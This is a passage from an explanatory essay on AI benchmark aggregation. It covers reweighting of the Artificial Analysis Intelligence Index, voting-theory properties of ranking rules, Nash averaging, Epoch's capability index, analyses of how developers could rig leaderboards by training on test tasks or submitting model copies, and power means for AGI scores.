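The mix of tasks in a benchmark also changes over time, as publishers retire tests that strong models have mastered and bring in harder ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, changed the tests in its Intelligence Index three times in September and October 2026. The index is a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the weights for version 4.1 in June, and the methodology page of Artificial Analysis records the later changes. The weights are percentages:

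| Test | What it tests | 4.1 (June) | 4.2 (Sept) | 4.3 (Sept) | 5.0 (Oct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | office work | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase | long office projects | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking | customer service | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | work across business apps | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench | work in a computer terminal | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
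| FrontierCode | changes to open-source software | – | – | – | 15 |
| AA-Omniscience | factual accuracy | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience | avoiding false answers | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GDP.pdf | long professional documents | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long texts | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | science questions | 6 | – | – | – |
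| CritPt | physics research | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific work in a terminal | – | – | – | 15 |

Some rows also don't show that a test's content changed. For example, version 4.3 of the index replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0, and version 5.0 uses a new selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. By October, none of the June tests remained in its original form.

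Most tests yield a percentage, but AA-Briefcase yields an Elo rating, which summarises wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore becomes 5 points out of 100 on the test and adds 0.75 points to the index, as much as a lead of 7.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench. This conversion, like any normalisation, is a choice. Artificial Analysis also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so that models added later can't change it.

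### Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day. Both models have several effort settings, which control how much they reason before answering, and "max" is the highest. The index was then at version 4.1.1, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gives Muse Spark 62 at max and 61 at the next setting down. The software developer Simon Willison, in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), quotes the company's first assessment of Astra, which placed it at 61 on the same version, level with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Muse Spark 1.3 (max).

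Version 4.2 followed on 4 September. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI second among the developers and Meta third. Version 4.3 came out within days, with these results from Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 66 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 63 | 51 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 62 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 61 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 (setting not named) | 53 (max) |

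The order of Muse Spark and Astra very probably reversed between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, but the sources do not confirm this at equal settings. For version 4.3, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Muse Spark 1.3* compares both models at max, and Astra leads 53 to 48. For version 4.1.1, the quoted assessment gives Muse Spark's setting but not Astra's. The company normally reports a model's best result first, so it would hardly have written that Astra trailed if Astra had been ahead at a higher setting. This is an inference, and the company's article on Astra cannot confirm it because it now gives the figures for version 4.3.

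Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in the first assessment and level with it on version 4.3. Muse Spark kept its one-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol at max. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists their scores as 62 and 61 before the changes, and afterwards they scored 48 and 47. Both scores fell by about 14 points because the tests were harder and the weights had changed, so the drop isn't evidence that either model got worse.

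### How large a margin reverses a lead

Suppose model X leads model Y by L points on a weighted average. A new test joins with weight w, and the old weights shrink in proportion to make room for it. If Y beats X on the new test by d points, X's lead becomes

(1 − w) × L − w × d

and Y overtakes X if d is greater than L × (1 − w)/w. With a lead of one point, Y needs a margin of more than 19 points on a test that gets 5 per cent of the weight, but less than 6 points on a test that gets 15 per cent.

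When n old tasks and the new one all count equally, the condition becomes d > nL, where nL is the leader's summed margin over the old tasks. In the four-task example, B needed two extra copies of T2 to pass A because A's summed margin is 15 points and each copy gives B only 10. Borda count works the same way, with points instead of scores. Under it, two extra copies of T1 leave all three models tied, and a third puts A first.

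When one test replaces another at the same weight, one model's lead over another on the index changes by that weight multiplied by the change in the gap between their test scores. AutomationBench-AA replaced τ³-Banking at a weight of 5 per cent, so a 20-point change in the gap would change the lead by one point. Changing the weights of existing tests can matter just as much. Muse Spark 1.3 (max) scored 52 per cent on τ³-Banking, the highest of any model and 17 points above its predecessor. At the old weight of 14 per cent, those 17 points contributed 2.4 of the five points it gained on the index. At the weight of 5 per cent in version 4.2, they would have contributed less than one.

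Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports enough separate results to trace most of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.3. The table converts both Elo ratings at the rate published for AA-Briefcase:

| Test | Weight | Astra's margin over Sol | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding false answers | 5% | 41 points | 2.05 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19.2 points | 1.92 |
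| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about 90 Elo | 0.68 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | about 9 points | 0.45 |
| Factual accuracy | 10% | 4 points | 0.40 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 points | 0.40 |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | about −45 Elo | −0.23 |

These add up to 5.7 points of the published six-point lead. The largest comes from a component with only 5 per cent of the weight, because Astra's hallucination rate was 51 per cent, compared with Sol's 92 per cent.

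The two models had tied on version 4.1.1, and on version 4.2 Astra was already four points ahead. Version 4.2 added two tests, and Astra led by about 85 Elo points on AA-Briefcase and about five percentage points on GDP.pdf. Together these margins account for only about 1.1 points of its lead on the index. The rest must come mainly from changes to the existing tests, which included new weights, the removal of GPQA Diamond and some changes to grading. Rounding makes the split approximate, but the new tests probably mattered less than the reweighting.

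A change in grading alone can also affect a model's score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most scores moved by less than a point when version 4.1.1 introduced new grader models and an updated τ³-Banking in August. Muse Spark 1.2, however, gained 2.7 points, more than the gaps between several of the leading models.

The company gave reasons for its September changes that do not depend on any one model: GPQA Diamond no longer separated the best models, the new tests were closer to real work, and private test sets are harder to prepare for. It also wrote that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. These are good reasons to change the tests, but they don't settle whether AA-Briefcase should have 15 per cent of the weight or 10.

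The gap between the two models kept growing, from five points to 20, with no new release of either model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* and *Muse Spark 1.3* describe the index by the categories that version 5 introduced, and they list Astra at 57 and Muse Spark at 37, both at max. Astra's score rose and Muse Spark's fell, so version 5 did not simply make the index harder for every model.

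### When two suites agree

Under the mean or Borda count, adding tasks cannot change which model leads if that model also leads on the new tasks, provided the original and new tasks cover the same models. Social choice theorists call this property reinforcement, or consistency. It holds because each model's combined total is the sum of its totals on the original and new tasks, so a model with the highest total on both also has the highest combined total. The models must be the same because Borda points depend on the number of rivals.

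In *Social Choice Scoring Functions* (1975), H. Peyton Young considered ordinal rules for choosing winners that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. He showed that such a rule satisfies both reinforcement and continuity only if it gives candidates points for their positions in each voter's ranking and picks the highest total. Continuity here means that enough copies of one group of voters will outweigh any other fixed group. Borda count and plurality are both rules of this kind. The theorem does not cover the mean, because the mean uses the size of the scores.

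The median, which many Atari papers report, lacks the property:

| Model | Suite 1 | Median | Suite 2 | Median | Median of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 50, 100 | 50 | 0, 21, 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Y | 49, 49, 49 | 49 | 20, 20, 90 | 20 | 49 |

X leads Y by one point on each suite but trails by 28 points on their union. A developer could truthfully report that X was better on both suites, while a publisher who pooled them would rank Y first.

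Reinforcement also limits what can explain a reversal. If a publisher adds tests and keeps the relative weights of the old ones, a model can overtake another only by beating it on the new tests taken together. The Intelligence Index does not guarantee this across versions. Between versions 4.1 and 4.2, the weight of GDPval-AA fell from 20 per cent to 10 while that of CritPt rose from 6 to 10, so the old tests alone could rank the models differently.

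### The choice of tasks as a lottery

Reinforcement does little to help a researcher choose the first suite. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that a method's reputation can depend on which tasks are popular when it appears. They re-ranked existing models on different selections of tasks from established benchmarks, including SuperGLUE and the image benchmark VTAB, and found that the order could change considerably.

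The four-task example has the same weakness. Its tasks can form 15 suites, including those with a single task. By the mean, A wins all eight suites that include T1 and B wins the other seven, so the winner depends only on whether T1 is included.

Dehghani and colleagues attribute the problem only partly to chance. Reviewers expect results on popular benchmarks, which makes those benchmarks even more popular, and researchers can pick tasks that suit their method. The remedies they discuss include statistical tests, clearer guidelines and "living" benchmarks that add new tasks over time. The Intelligence Index is a living benchmark in this sense. Regular updates prevent developers from working towards a fixed target for years, but they make each ranking depend on its date.

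### Nash averaging

A suite that keeps growing will eventually contain tasks that test almost the same thing. One way to stop copies from gaining influence is to calculate the task weights from the score matrix. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method for this called Nash averaging, which treats evaluation as a game. One player picks a model to make the score high, and the other picks a task to make it low. Each may choose at random, using any probabilities they like. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities, and the second player's probabilities become the task weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

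In this game the opponent picks tasks, and the size of the scores matters. The maximal lotteries in the previous section also come from a game, but one where both players pick models and only the order of the scores counts.

In the four-task example, the task player never picks T2 or T3, because every model scores lower on T4. That leaves T1 and T4. If T1 has probability q, the expected score is 30 + 65q for A, 50 − 10q for B and 45 + 5q for C. The task player wants the highest of these to be as low as possible, which happens where A and B are level, at q = 4/15. The table compares the result with equal weights, and with weights that treat T2 and T3 as a single task:

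| Weights | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 56.3 | 52.5 | 51.3 |
| T2 and T3 share one weight | 33% | 17% | 17% | 33% | 58.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Nash averaging | 27% | 0% | 0% | 73% | 47.3 | 47.3 | 46.3 |

Copying a task has no effect under Nash averaging. A copy of T1 would share the original's 27 per cent weight, and copies of T2 would get no weight. Copying a model has no effect either, because the copy gives the first player no new option.

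This protection has two drawbacks. T2 and T3 get no weight, although they contain half of the results. The weights also depend on the level of the scores. If every model gained 40 points on T4, their relative performance and their order by the plain mean would stay the same, but T4's weight would fall from 73 per cent to zero because it would no longer be the harder task. The scores therefore need a common scale before the game starts, which brings back the problem of normalisation.

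Nash averaging also fails IIA. Suppose a new model scores 100, 55, 55 and 35, five points more than A on every task. The weight of T1 falls to 20 per cent, and the weighted averages become 48 for B and the new model, 46 for C and 43 for A. A drops from joint first to last, although the task scores of A, B and C have not changed. Under the plain mean, A would have dropped only one place.

### Weights that tolerate near-copies

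Exact copies are rare in practice. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, point out that protections against exact copies can fail as soon as a copy differs slightly from the original. They set out a method for near-copies that has two steps. The designer chooses a measure of distance between tasks, and a weighting function then turns the distances into weights that add up to 1. They propose these axioms for the function:

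| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Positivity | Every task has some weight. |
| Symmetry | Tasks that occupy equivalent positions have equal weights. |
| Clone fairness | Tasks that are very close together have nearly equal weights. |
| Continuity | A small change to the tasks changes each weight only slightly. |
| Locality | A near-copy changes only the weights of tasks in its neighbourhood. |

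Nash averaging violates positivity in the four-task example. Equal weights violate locality, because another copy of T2 reduces the weights of T1 and T4 as well as that of T2. Weighting each task by one divided by the size of its group, as Rofin and colleagues do, works when any two tasks are either in the same group or equally unlike. It is harder to apply when tasks are partly alike, because a designer would have to decide how similar two tasks must be to form a group.

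It is natural to also require that a cluster of near-copies have the same total weight as a single task in its place. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this conflicts with treating near-copies fairly. If one task is far from a cluster of three, then by symmetry the cluster and the lone task should get about half the weight each. If the three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as one task within the cluster, so they get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. As the cluster shrinks, the difference between the two arrangements vanishes, but the third task's weight still jumps between 1/6 and 1/4. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore drop this requirement and keep the milder locality axiom. They prove that suitable functions exist when tasks are points in Euclidean space, and propose approximating the weights by random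 sampling.

Their method's results depend a good deal on the distance between tasks, which they leave the designer to define. They give GLUE's CoLA and SST-2 as an example of similar tasks. Both involve judging a single sentence, but CoLA tests grammar and SST-2 tests sentiment, so a distance based on the skill tested might place them far apart.

A designer could instead measure the distance between two tasks by how similarly models score on them. In the four-task example, T2 and T3 would then count as perfect copies, and making them share one weight would more than double A's lead over B, from 3.75 points to 8.3. However, T2 and T3 might be quite different tasks that both show B to be better, in which case they are independent evidence and discounting them is a mistake. The designer cannot tell from the scores alone which is true. The distances could also change when models are added, so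 the order of two models could depend on which others are listed. A distance based on the content of the tasks avoids that dependence.

Artificial Analysis handles similarity more simply, by deciding which category each test belongs to instead of measuring the distance between tests. When AA-Briefcase joined the other tests of agents in version 4.2, the category's total weight fell from 34 to 30 per cent, so the new test's weight came from the other tests in the category. But when GDP.pdf joined the General category, that category's weight rose from 18 to 30 per cent. Version 5.0 then moved GDP.pdf to Knowledge Work and halved its weight.

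### Epoch's index of a single ability

All these methods work best when every model has a result for every test. When results are missing, a plain average can rank one model above another that is better on every kind of test. Suppose model X scores 90 on easy tests and 40 on hard ones, while Y scores 85 and 35. If X has results for one easy test and three hard ones, and Y has results for three easy tests and one hard one, X averages 52.5 and Y averages 72.5.

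The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, old and new. It assumes that each model has one underlying ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score, between 0 and 1, follows a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and one two units above should score 88 per cent. Epoch can't observe C, D or a directly, so it estimates them together by looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores.

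Missing results then distort the scores less. If other models' results show that the hard tests are hard, X's 40 counts for more than Y's 85 on an easy one, and X ranks higher. Overlapping results also link benchmarks from different years, so adding a harder benchmark need not lower every model's score, as a new version of the Intelligence Index can. Epoch lists a model only if it has at least four benchmark results.

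The formula does not determine the zero point or unit of the ability scale. For example, adding 10 to every C and D leaves all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice only relabels the final scale, so it cannot change the ranking, whereas dividing each task's scores by a competitor's can.

How much a benchmark affects Epoch's estimate of a model's ability depends on where the model falls on the benchmark's curve, not on weights chosen by hand. With a slope of 1, raising a model's ability by 0.1 adds 2.5 points to an expected score of 50 per cent, but only 0.2 points to one of 98 per cent. A result near 98 per cent is therefore compatible with a wide range of abilities and does little to narrow the estimate. Epoch can keep saturated tests because they still help to place weaker models, whereas Artificial Analysis has to remove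 them.

The drawback is that the ECI assumes one number describes a model. Two models with the same ability should then have the same expected score on every benchmark, and any other pattern counts as error. Epoch AI acknowledges that specialised models can have a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field, and it publishes separate indices for some fields. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Such differences are unlikely to be minor exceptions, since Epoch's analysis of benchmark scores, described earlier, attributed only about half of the variation to the main component.

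The index's measure of general ability also depends on which benchmarks are included. If Epoch added five near-copies of a programming test, the estimates would shift towards values that fit programming results well, and models that are good at programming would probably rise. Epoch aims for a diverse collection, but it doesn't mention any discount for copies in its description of the index. The index doesn't satisfy IIA either. Because Epoch estimates everything together, new results can slightly change the scores of models whose own results haven't changed, and two models with nearly equal scores could swap places.

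Epoch leaves out benchmarks that report Elo ratings, because the curve needs scores between 0 and 1. The model corrects for the difficulty of the tests that a developer reports, but not for selective reporting of those that went well. Epoch reduces this bias by running benchmarks itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which also publish unflattering results.

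## MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard: how many tasks must be gamed to top a leaderboard

A developer can raise a model's scores by training it on a benchmark's test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Polina Gordienko and three co-authors treat such training as a form of election manipulation and calculate how many tasks a developer would have to train on to move a model into first place. For most models, the number is highest when the leaderboard ranks by mean win rate, but the gap between it and other ranking methods shrinks for models already near the top.

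### Training as bribery

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that voters can manipulate nearly any voting method with three or more candidates, unless one voter decides everything. Later researchers therefore studied how hard manipulation is, both for voters and for outsiders who bribe them. *Swap Bribery* (2009) introduced a variant called shift bribery, in which someone pays voters to move a favoured candidate up their rankings without reordering the other candidates.

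Training a model on a task's test questions has the same effect on that task's ranking, moving the model up while its rivals keep their order. The task corresponds to the bribed voter, and the cost of training corresponds to the bribe. Gordienko's team assume that this cost is the same however far the model rises, so a developer who trains on a task's questions may as well move the model to the top of that task's ranking. The two problems are then identical for any ordinal rule under which rising on one task never lowers a model's overall position.

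Under Borda count, and so under mean win rate if there are no ties, finding the smallest set of tasks that puts a model first is NP-hard, as is finding the Kemeny consensus. This gives a benchmark little protection, because real cases can be much easier than the worst ones. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) has 24 tasks in the study's data, so a computer can check every subset, of which there are fewer than 17 million. For larger suites, *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* (2019) provides fast approximate methods for Borda count. According to Gordienko's team, one of these finds a set with at most one and a half times the smallest possible number of tasks, plus one. The team did not need to approximate, because standard software found the exact answers for every model on two benchmarks. The whole analysis took about two hours on a laptop.

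Nor does a cheat need the cheapest set. Someone who trains on every task has no problem to solve.

### The smallest number of tasks

The paper's main measure, instance-level robustness, is the smallest number of tasks a developer must train a model on to put it first, or tied for first, on a given leaderboard. The calculations assume that the model gets a perfect score on each of those tasks and that no other score changes.

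Under the mean, the model has to make up the difference between its total score and the leader's. Training on a task adds 100 minus the model's present score. For any number of tasks, the developer gains most by choosing those with the most room for improvement. Let g(1), g(2) and so on be the possible gains, largest first, and n the number of tasks. The answer is the smallest k for which

g(1) + … + g(k) ≥ n × (leader's mean − model's mean)

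In the original four-task example, C is 20 points behind A in total and could gain 55 on T4, so one task is enough.

The other rules reward a perfect score differently. Suppose 101 models take ten tasks. The leader scores 80 and ranks fifth on every task, behind different models each time. The developer's model scores 60 and ranks 50th on every task.

| Rule | What training on one task achieves | Tasks needed |
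|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 of the 200 points that the model lacks | 5 |
| Median | one more score of at least 80, of the five required | 5 |
| Pairwise majority | one more win over every rival, of the five required | 5 |
| Mean win rate | 50 of the 450 places that the model lacks | 9 |

With an even number of tasks, the paper uses the higher of the two middle scores as the median. A perfect score is 20 points above the leader's, and under the mean this surplus makes up for tasks where the model is still behind. Under mean win rate, training on a task lifts the model 49 places on that task and pushes the leader down one. The model is then only five places ahead of the leader there, but still 45 places behind on every task it wasn't trained on.

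Finding the smallest set of tasks to game is also harder under mean win rate and pairwise majority because the same set has to work against every rival. A task that helps against the leader may do little against the model in second place. Gordienko's team therefore set a separate condition for each rival and searched for the smallest set that meets all of them.

### Results on the two leaderboards

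For MMLU, the team used HELM's results for the 22 models with complete scores and treated each of the 57 subjects as a task. The BBH results cover 4,507 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each model in turn became the one whose developer cheats:

| Rule | MMLU: median number of subjects | MMLU: models that need five or fewer | BBH: median number of tasks | BBH: models that need five or fewer |
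|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 14% (0–32) | 13 | 0.98% (0.56–1.50) |
| Median | 23 | 9% (0–18) | 12 | 1.04% (0.57–1.65) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 5% (0–12) | 12 | 0.33% (0.12–0.60) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 5% (0–12) | 22 | 0.49% (0.23–0.81) |

The brackets give 95 per cent intervals, calculated by resampling whole groups of models from the same developer or account, since such models tend to be alike. The MMLU intervals are wide because there are few developers. Of the 22 models, 14 per cent is three models and 5 per cent is one. That one must be the model already in first place, which needs no training to lead, so no other model could have taken the lead by training on five subjects under mean win rate or pairwise majority.

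To top the MMLU leaderboard, a typical model would need to game 78 per cent of the subjects under mean win rate, compared with 28 per cent under the mean. On BBH the figures are 92 and 54 per cent. Pairwise majority reached its highest possible values, 29 of 57 MMLU subjects and 12 of 24 BBH tasks. A model that comes first on that many cannot lose to any rival by majority, so it never needs to game more. The median has the same maximum values.

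Choosing carefully which tasks to game helps a cheat more under the mean than under mean win rate. On MMLU, the typical model needed to game about 57 per cent as many subjects under the mean as it would have if every subject had offered the average gain. Under mean win rate, the figure was about 90 per cent.

The effort needed to top a leaderboard can also be measured in questions. MMLU's subjects range from 100 to 1,534 questions, and a developer could choose to game the short ones. When the team counted questions instead of subjects, the share of MMLU that a developer would typically have to game under pairwise majority fell from about half to about a quarter. Under mean win rate, it was still 60 per cent.

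### Models near the top

A model in the middle of the table that suddenly took first place would attract suspicion. Cheating is a more realistic temptation for a developer whose model is already close to the lead, and here the differences between the rules are smaller. The team repeated the analysis for the quarter of models with the highest mean scores:

| Models | Mean | Median | Pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
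|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, top 6 of 22 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 18 | 21 |
| BBH, top 1,127 of 4,507 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| BBH with one model per account, top 180 of 718 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 13 |

Mean win rate still requires the most tasks, but on MMLU it now needs 37 per cent of the subjects, only three more than pairwise majority. The ten-task example suggests why. If a model and the leader each have a constant rank across tasks, the share of tasks the model needs under mean win rate is 1 − (leader's rank ÷ model's rank). With the leader in fifth place, a model in 50th needs 90 per cent of tasks, while a model in tenth needs 50 per cent, the same as under pairwise majority.

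Among the strongest models on BBH, pairwise majority was harder to game than mean win rate. The percentages imply that 22 models could reach the top by gaming five tasks or fewer under mean win rate, compared with 15 under pairwise majority. Mean win rate required gaming at least as many tasks as pairwise majority for all but 34 of the 4,507 models, but at least some of those 34 are among these strong contenders.

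### How much depends on the assumptions

Assuming perfect scores makes cheating look easier than it is, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Training on leaked questions may improve a score only partly and may damage performance on other tasks. The assumption also affects the comparison between rules, because the mean is the only one of the four that rewards every extra point. If training raised the model in the ten-task example to only 85, and 85 were still enough for first place on each task, the mean would require eight tasks instead of five, while mean win rate would still require nine. Mean win rate's advantage over the mean on MMLU and BBH may therefore shrink when cheating is less successful.

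The calculations also assume that only one developer cheats. If rivals also train on the test questions, the scores to beat rise, and if the leaderboard already includes such models, some of the starting scores are already inflated.

Gordienko's team argue that training on more tasks costs more and is more likely to be detected. The risk of detection seems the stronger deterrent. The 24 BBH tasks contain only 5,761 questions in total, so a developer prepared to train on 13 of them could probably add the rest at little extra cost. A model with perfect scores on all 24 would come first under all four rules. Mean win rate is therefore useful mainly against a developer who wants to leave most of the benchmark untouched, perhaps to avoid being caught.

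### Cheating with extra models

The analysis keeps the list of rivals fixed, but mean win rate depends on that list, which is one reason HELM abandoned that metric. A developer who can submit many models might exploit this dependence.

In *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) study candidates so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other. They prove that under Borda count, adding copies of any candidate can bring it at least level with the leader unless some rival beats it on every ballot. This assumes that all voters rank the copies in the same order. The number of extra copies needed to catch a rival with more points is that rival's lead divided by the number of ballots on which the favoured candidate beats that rival, rounded up. Catching the leader takes the largest of these numbers across all such rivals.

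In the four-task example, A is last under Borda count with 2 points, while B has 6. A beats B only on T1, so adding four slightly weaker copies of A to the leaderboard ties A and B at 18 points, and adding a fifth puts A first. A's developer can do this without training on any test questions.

Copies can also replace some of the training. In the ten-task example, the leader beats the developer's model on every task, so copies alone would not help. But suppose the developer trains the model on eight tasks and also submits slightly weaker versions with the same training. Each version ranks between the model and the leader on all eight tasks. After the training, the model is still 50 places behind in total, so the developer needs seven versions to close the gap. With only five trained tasks, the developer would need 40. Under the mean, the median or pairwise majority, the extra versions would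 make no difference.

The copies have to be weaker than the original, however. If they are identical and each tie counts as half a win, they help only against rivals that the original beats on more than half of the tasks. Elkind and colleagues find much the same limit in elections where voters may order the copies in any way. A manipulator usually cannot control that order, but a developer has more control, since a smaller or less thoroughly trained version of a model may well be worse at every task. A weaker version can also affect the ranking when nobody intends to cheat, as when the presence of Cohere's medium-sized model decided the order of the top two on HELM.

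The closest experimental evidence comes from arenas, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Most arenas convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and uses the difference between two models' strengths to predict how often one will beat the other. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, cite earlier work showing that this method in effect optimises for Borda count. They took more than 100,000 public votes from LMArena, covering 55 models. For each model, they added ten copies of whichever other model would help it most, assuming the copies would get the same results as the original. Most models rose one to seven places, and one went from 19th to fourth.

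Fleisig and colleagues did not try this on a live ranking. They expect the amount of manipulation required to grow roughly in proportion to the number of votes in an arena. Their result also concerns votes on pairs of answers, so it supports the theory for benchmarks ranked by win rate but does not measure the effect on those benchmarks.

Arenas also reward copies for a different reason. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that each copy of a model receives its own random set of votes, so a developer who submits several has several chances of a lucky score. In their simulations, based on Arena's scores in January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. This advantage comes from noise and would vanish with unlimited votes. It doesn't exist in a fixed score matrix, where exact copies get the same scores.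 Repeated runs of a benchmark can also produce lucky results, but these would help under the mean as well.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most from a Chatbot Arena policy that let developers test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In its simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points. Fleisig and colleagues note that the extent of these concerns is disputed. The paper's findings are evidence that developers can benefit from choosing among versions, but not that they have used weaker models to push rivals down, because private variants do not appear on the public list.

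Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance, and that no model be allowed to score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Developers would then gain nothing from a copy that scored well by luck. On a benchmark ranked by win rate, weaker versions could still take places between two rivals, because they would remain on the list. Fleisig and colleagues suggest preventing anyone from submitting many similar models at once. They also tested a method that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It reduced the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

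Another option is a voting rule that copies cannot affect. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022), in *Obvious Independence of Clones*, discuss two such rules that also choose any model that beats every rival by majority. The simpler one, Ranked Pairs, accepts majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. But a model that comes first on more than half of the tasks beats every rival by majority, so under either rule a developer could secure first place by training on 13 of BBH's 24 tasks. Under mean win rate, a typical model would need to be trained on 22.

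## AGI scores and safety leaderboards: how an average hides a weak dimension

Training on a few tasks can put a model first by mean score because gains on those tasks make up for losses on the others. High scores can also hide low ones when nobody is gaming the benchmark. On Atari, MuZero had a higher mean score than Agent57 despite doing very badly on six games. This is a bigger problem when a weak result matters more than a strong one, as may be true of safety leaderboards and of scores that measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly human-level ability.

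### From the mean to the minimum

A family of formulas called power means runs from full compensation to none. For positive scores s(1), …, s(n) on n tasks and a number p, the power mean is

((s(1)^p + … + s(n)^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the minimum. In the original four-task example, the winner changes twice along the way:

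| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56.25 | 51.67 | 47.70 | 30 |
| B | 52.50 | 51.80 | 51.06 | 40 |
| C | 51.25 | 51.08 | 50.90 | 45 |

B has only just passed A at the geometric mean, and C takes the lead once p is below about −1.3.

Lowering p makes a point worth more on tasks where a model is weak, because a small gain on a task with score s raises the average in proportion to s^(p − 1). Model A scores 30 on T4 and 95 on T1. A point on T4 is worth one point on T1 under the arithmetic mean, about three under the geometric mean and about ten under the harmonic mean.

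The right value of p depends on how people will use the model. Suppose the scores are success rates. If each job needs one of the four skills, and each skill is needed equally often, the arithmetic mean is the share of jobs the model completes. If every job needs all four skills and failures are independent, that share is the product of the scores, which is 7.2 per cent for B, 7.1 for A and 6.8 for C. The product ranks models in the same order as the geometric mean. The minimum suits cases where an opponent picks the task, as when an attacker looks for the kind of misuse a model resists least.

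### Ten domains and one AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests, and give each domain 10 of the 100 points:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
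|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, while GPT-5 did so only in memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. GPT-5's total was more than double GPT-4's, despite no progress in storage, retrieval or speed. A very different system, with 5.7 points in every domain, would have the same total as GPT-5.

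As with the capped mean for Atari, mathematical ability beyond what earns the full 10 points cannot make up for poor memory. Under every power mean, a total of 100 requires full marks in every domain. The choice of rule affects only how to interpret lower totals, such as whether a score of 57 means that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI.

The table from Hendrycks and colleagues describes two models, from 2023 and 2025, that are no longer current, but it remains in use. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes its machine scores from it. Newer proposals also average scores. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) bases half of its generality score on the mean of several cognitive domains and half on sensorimotor ability, so a system with no sensorimotor ability could still reach half the maximum.

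### A measure that penalises uneven scores

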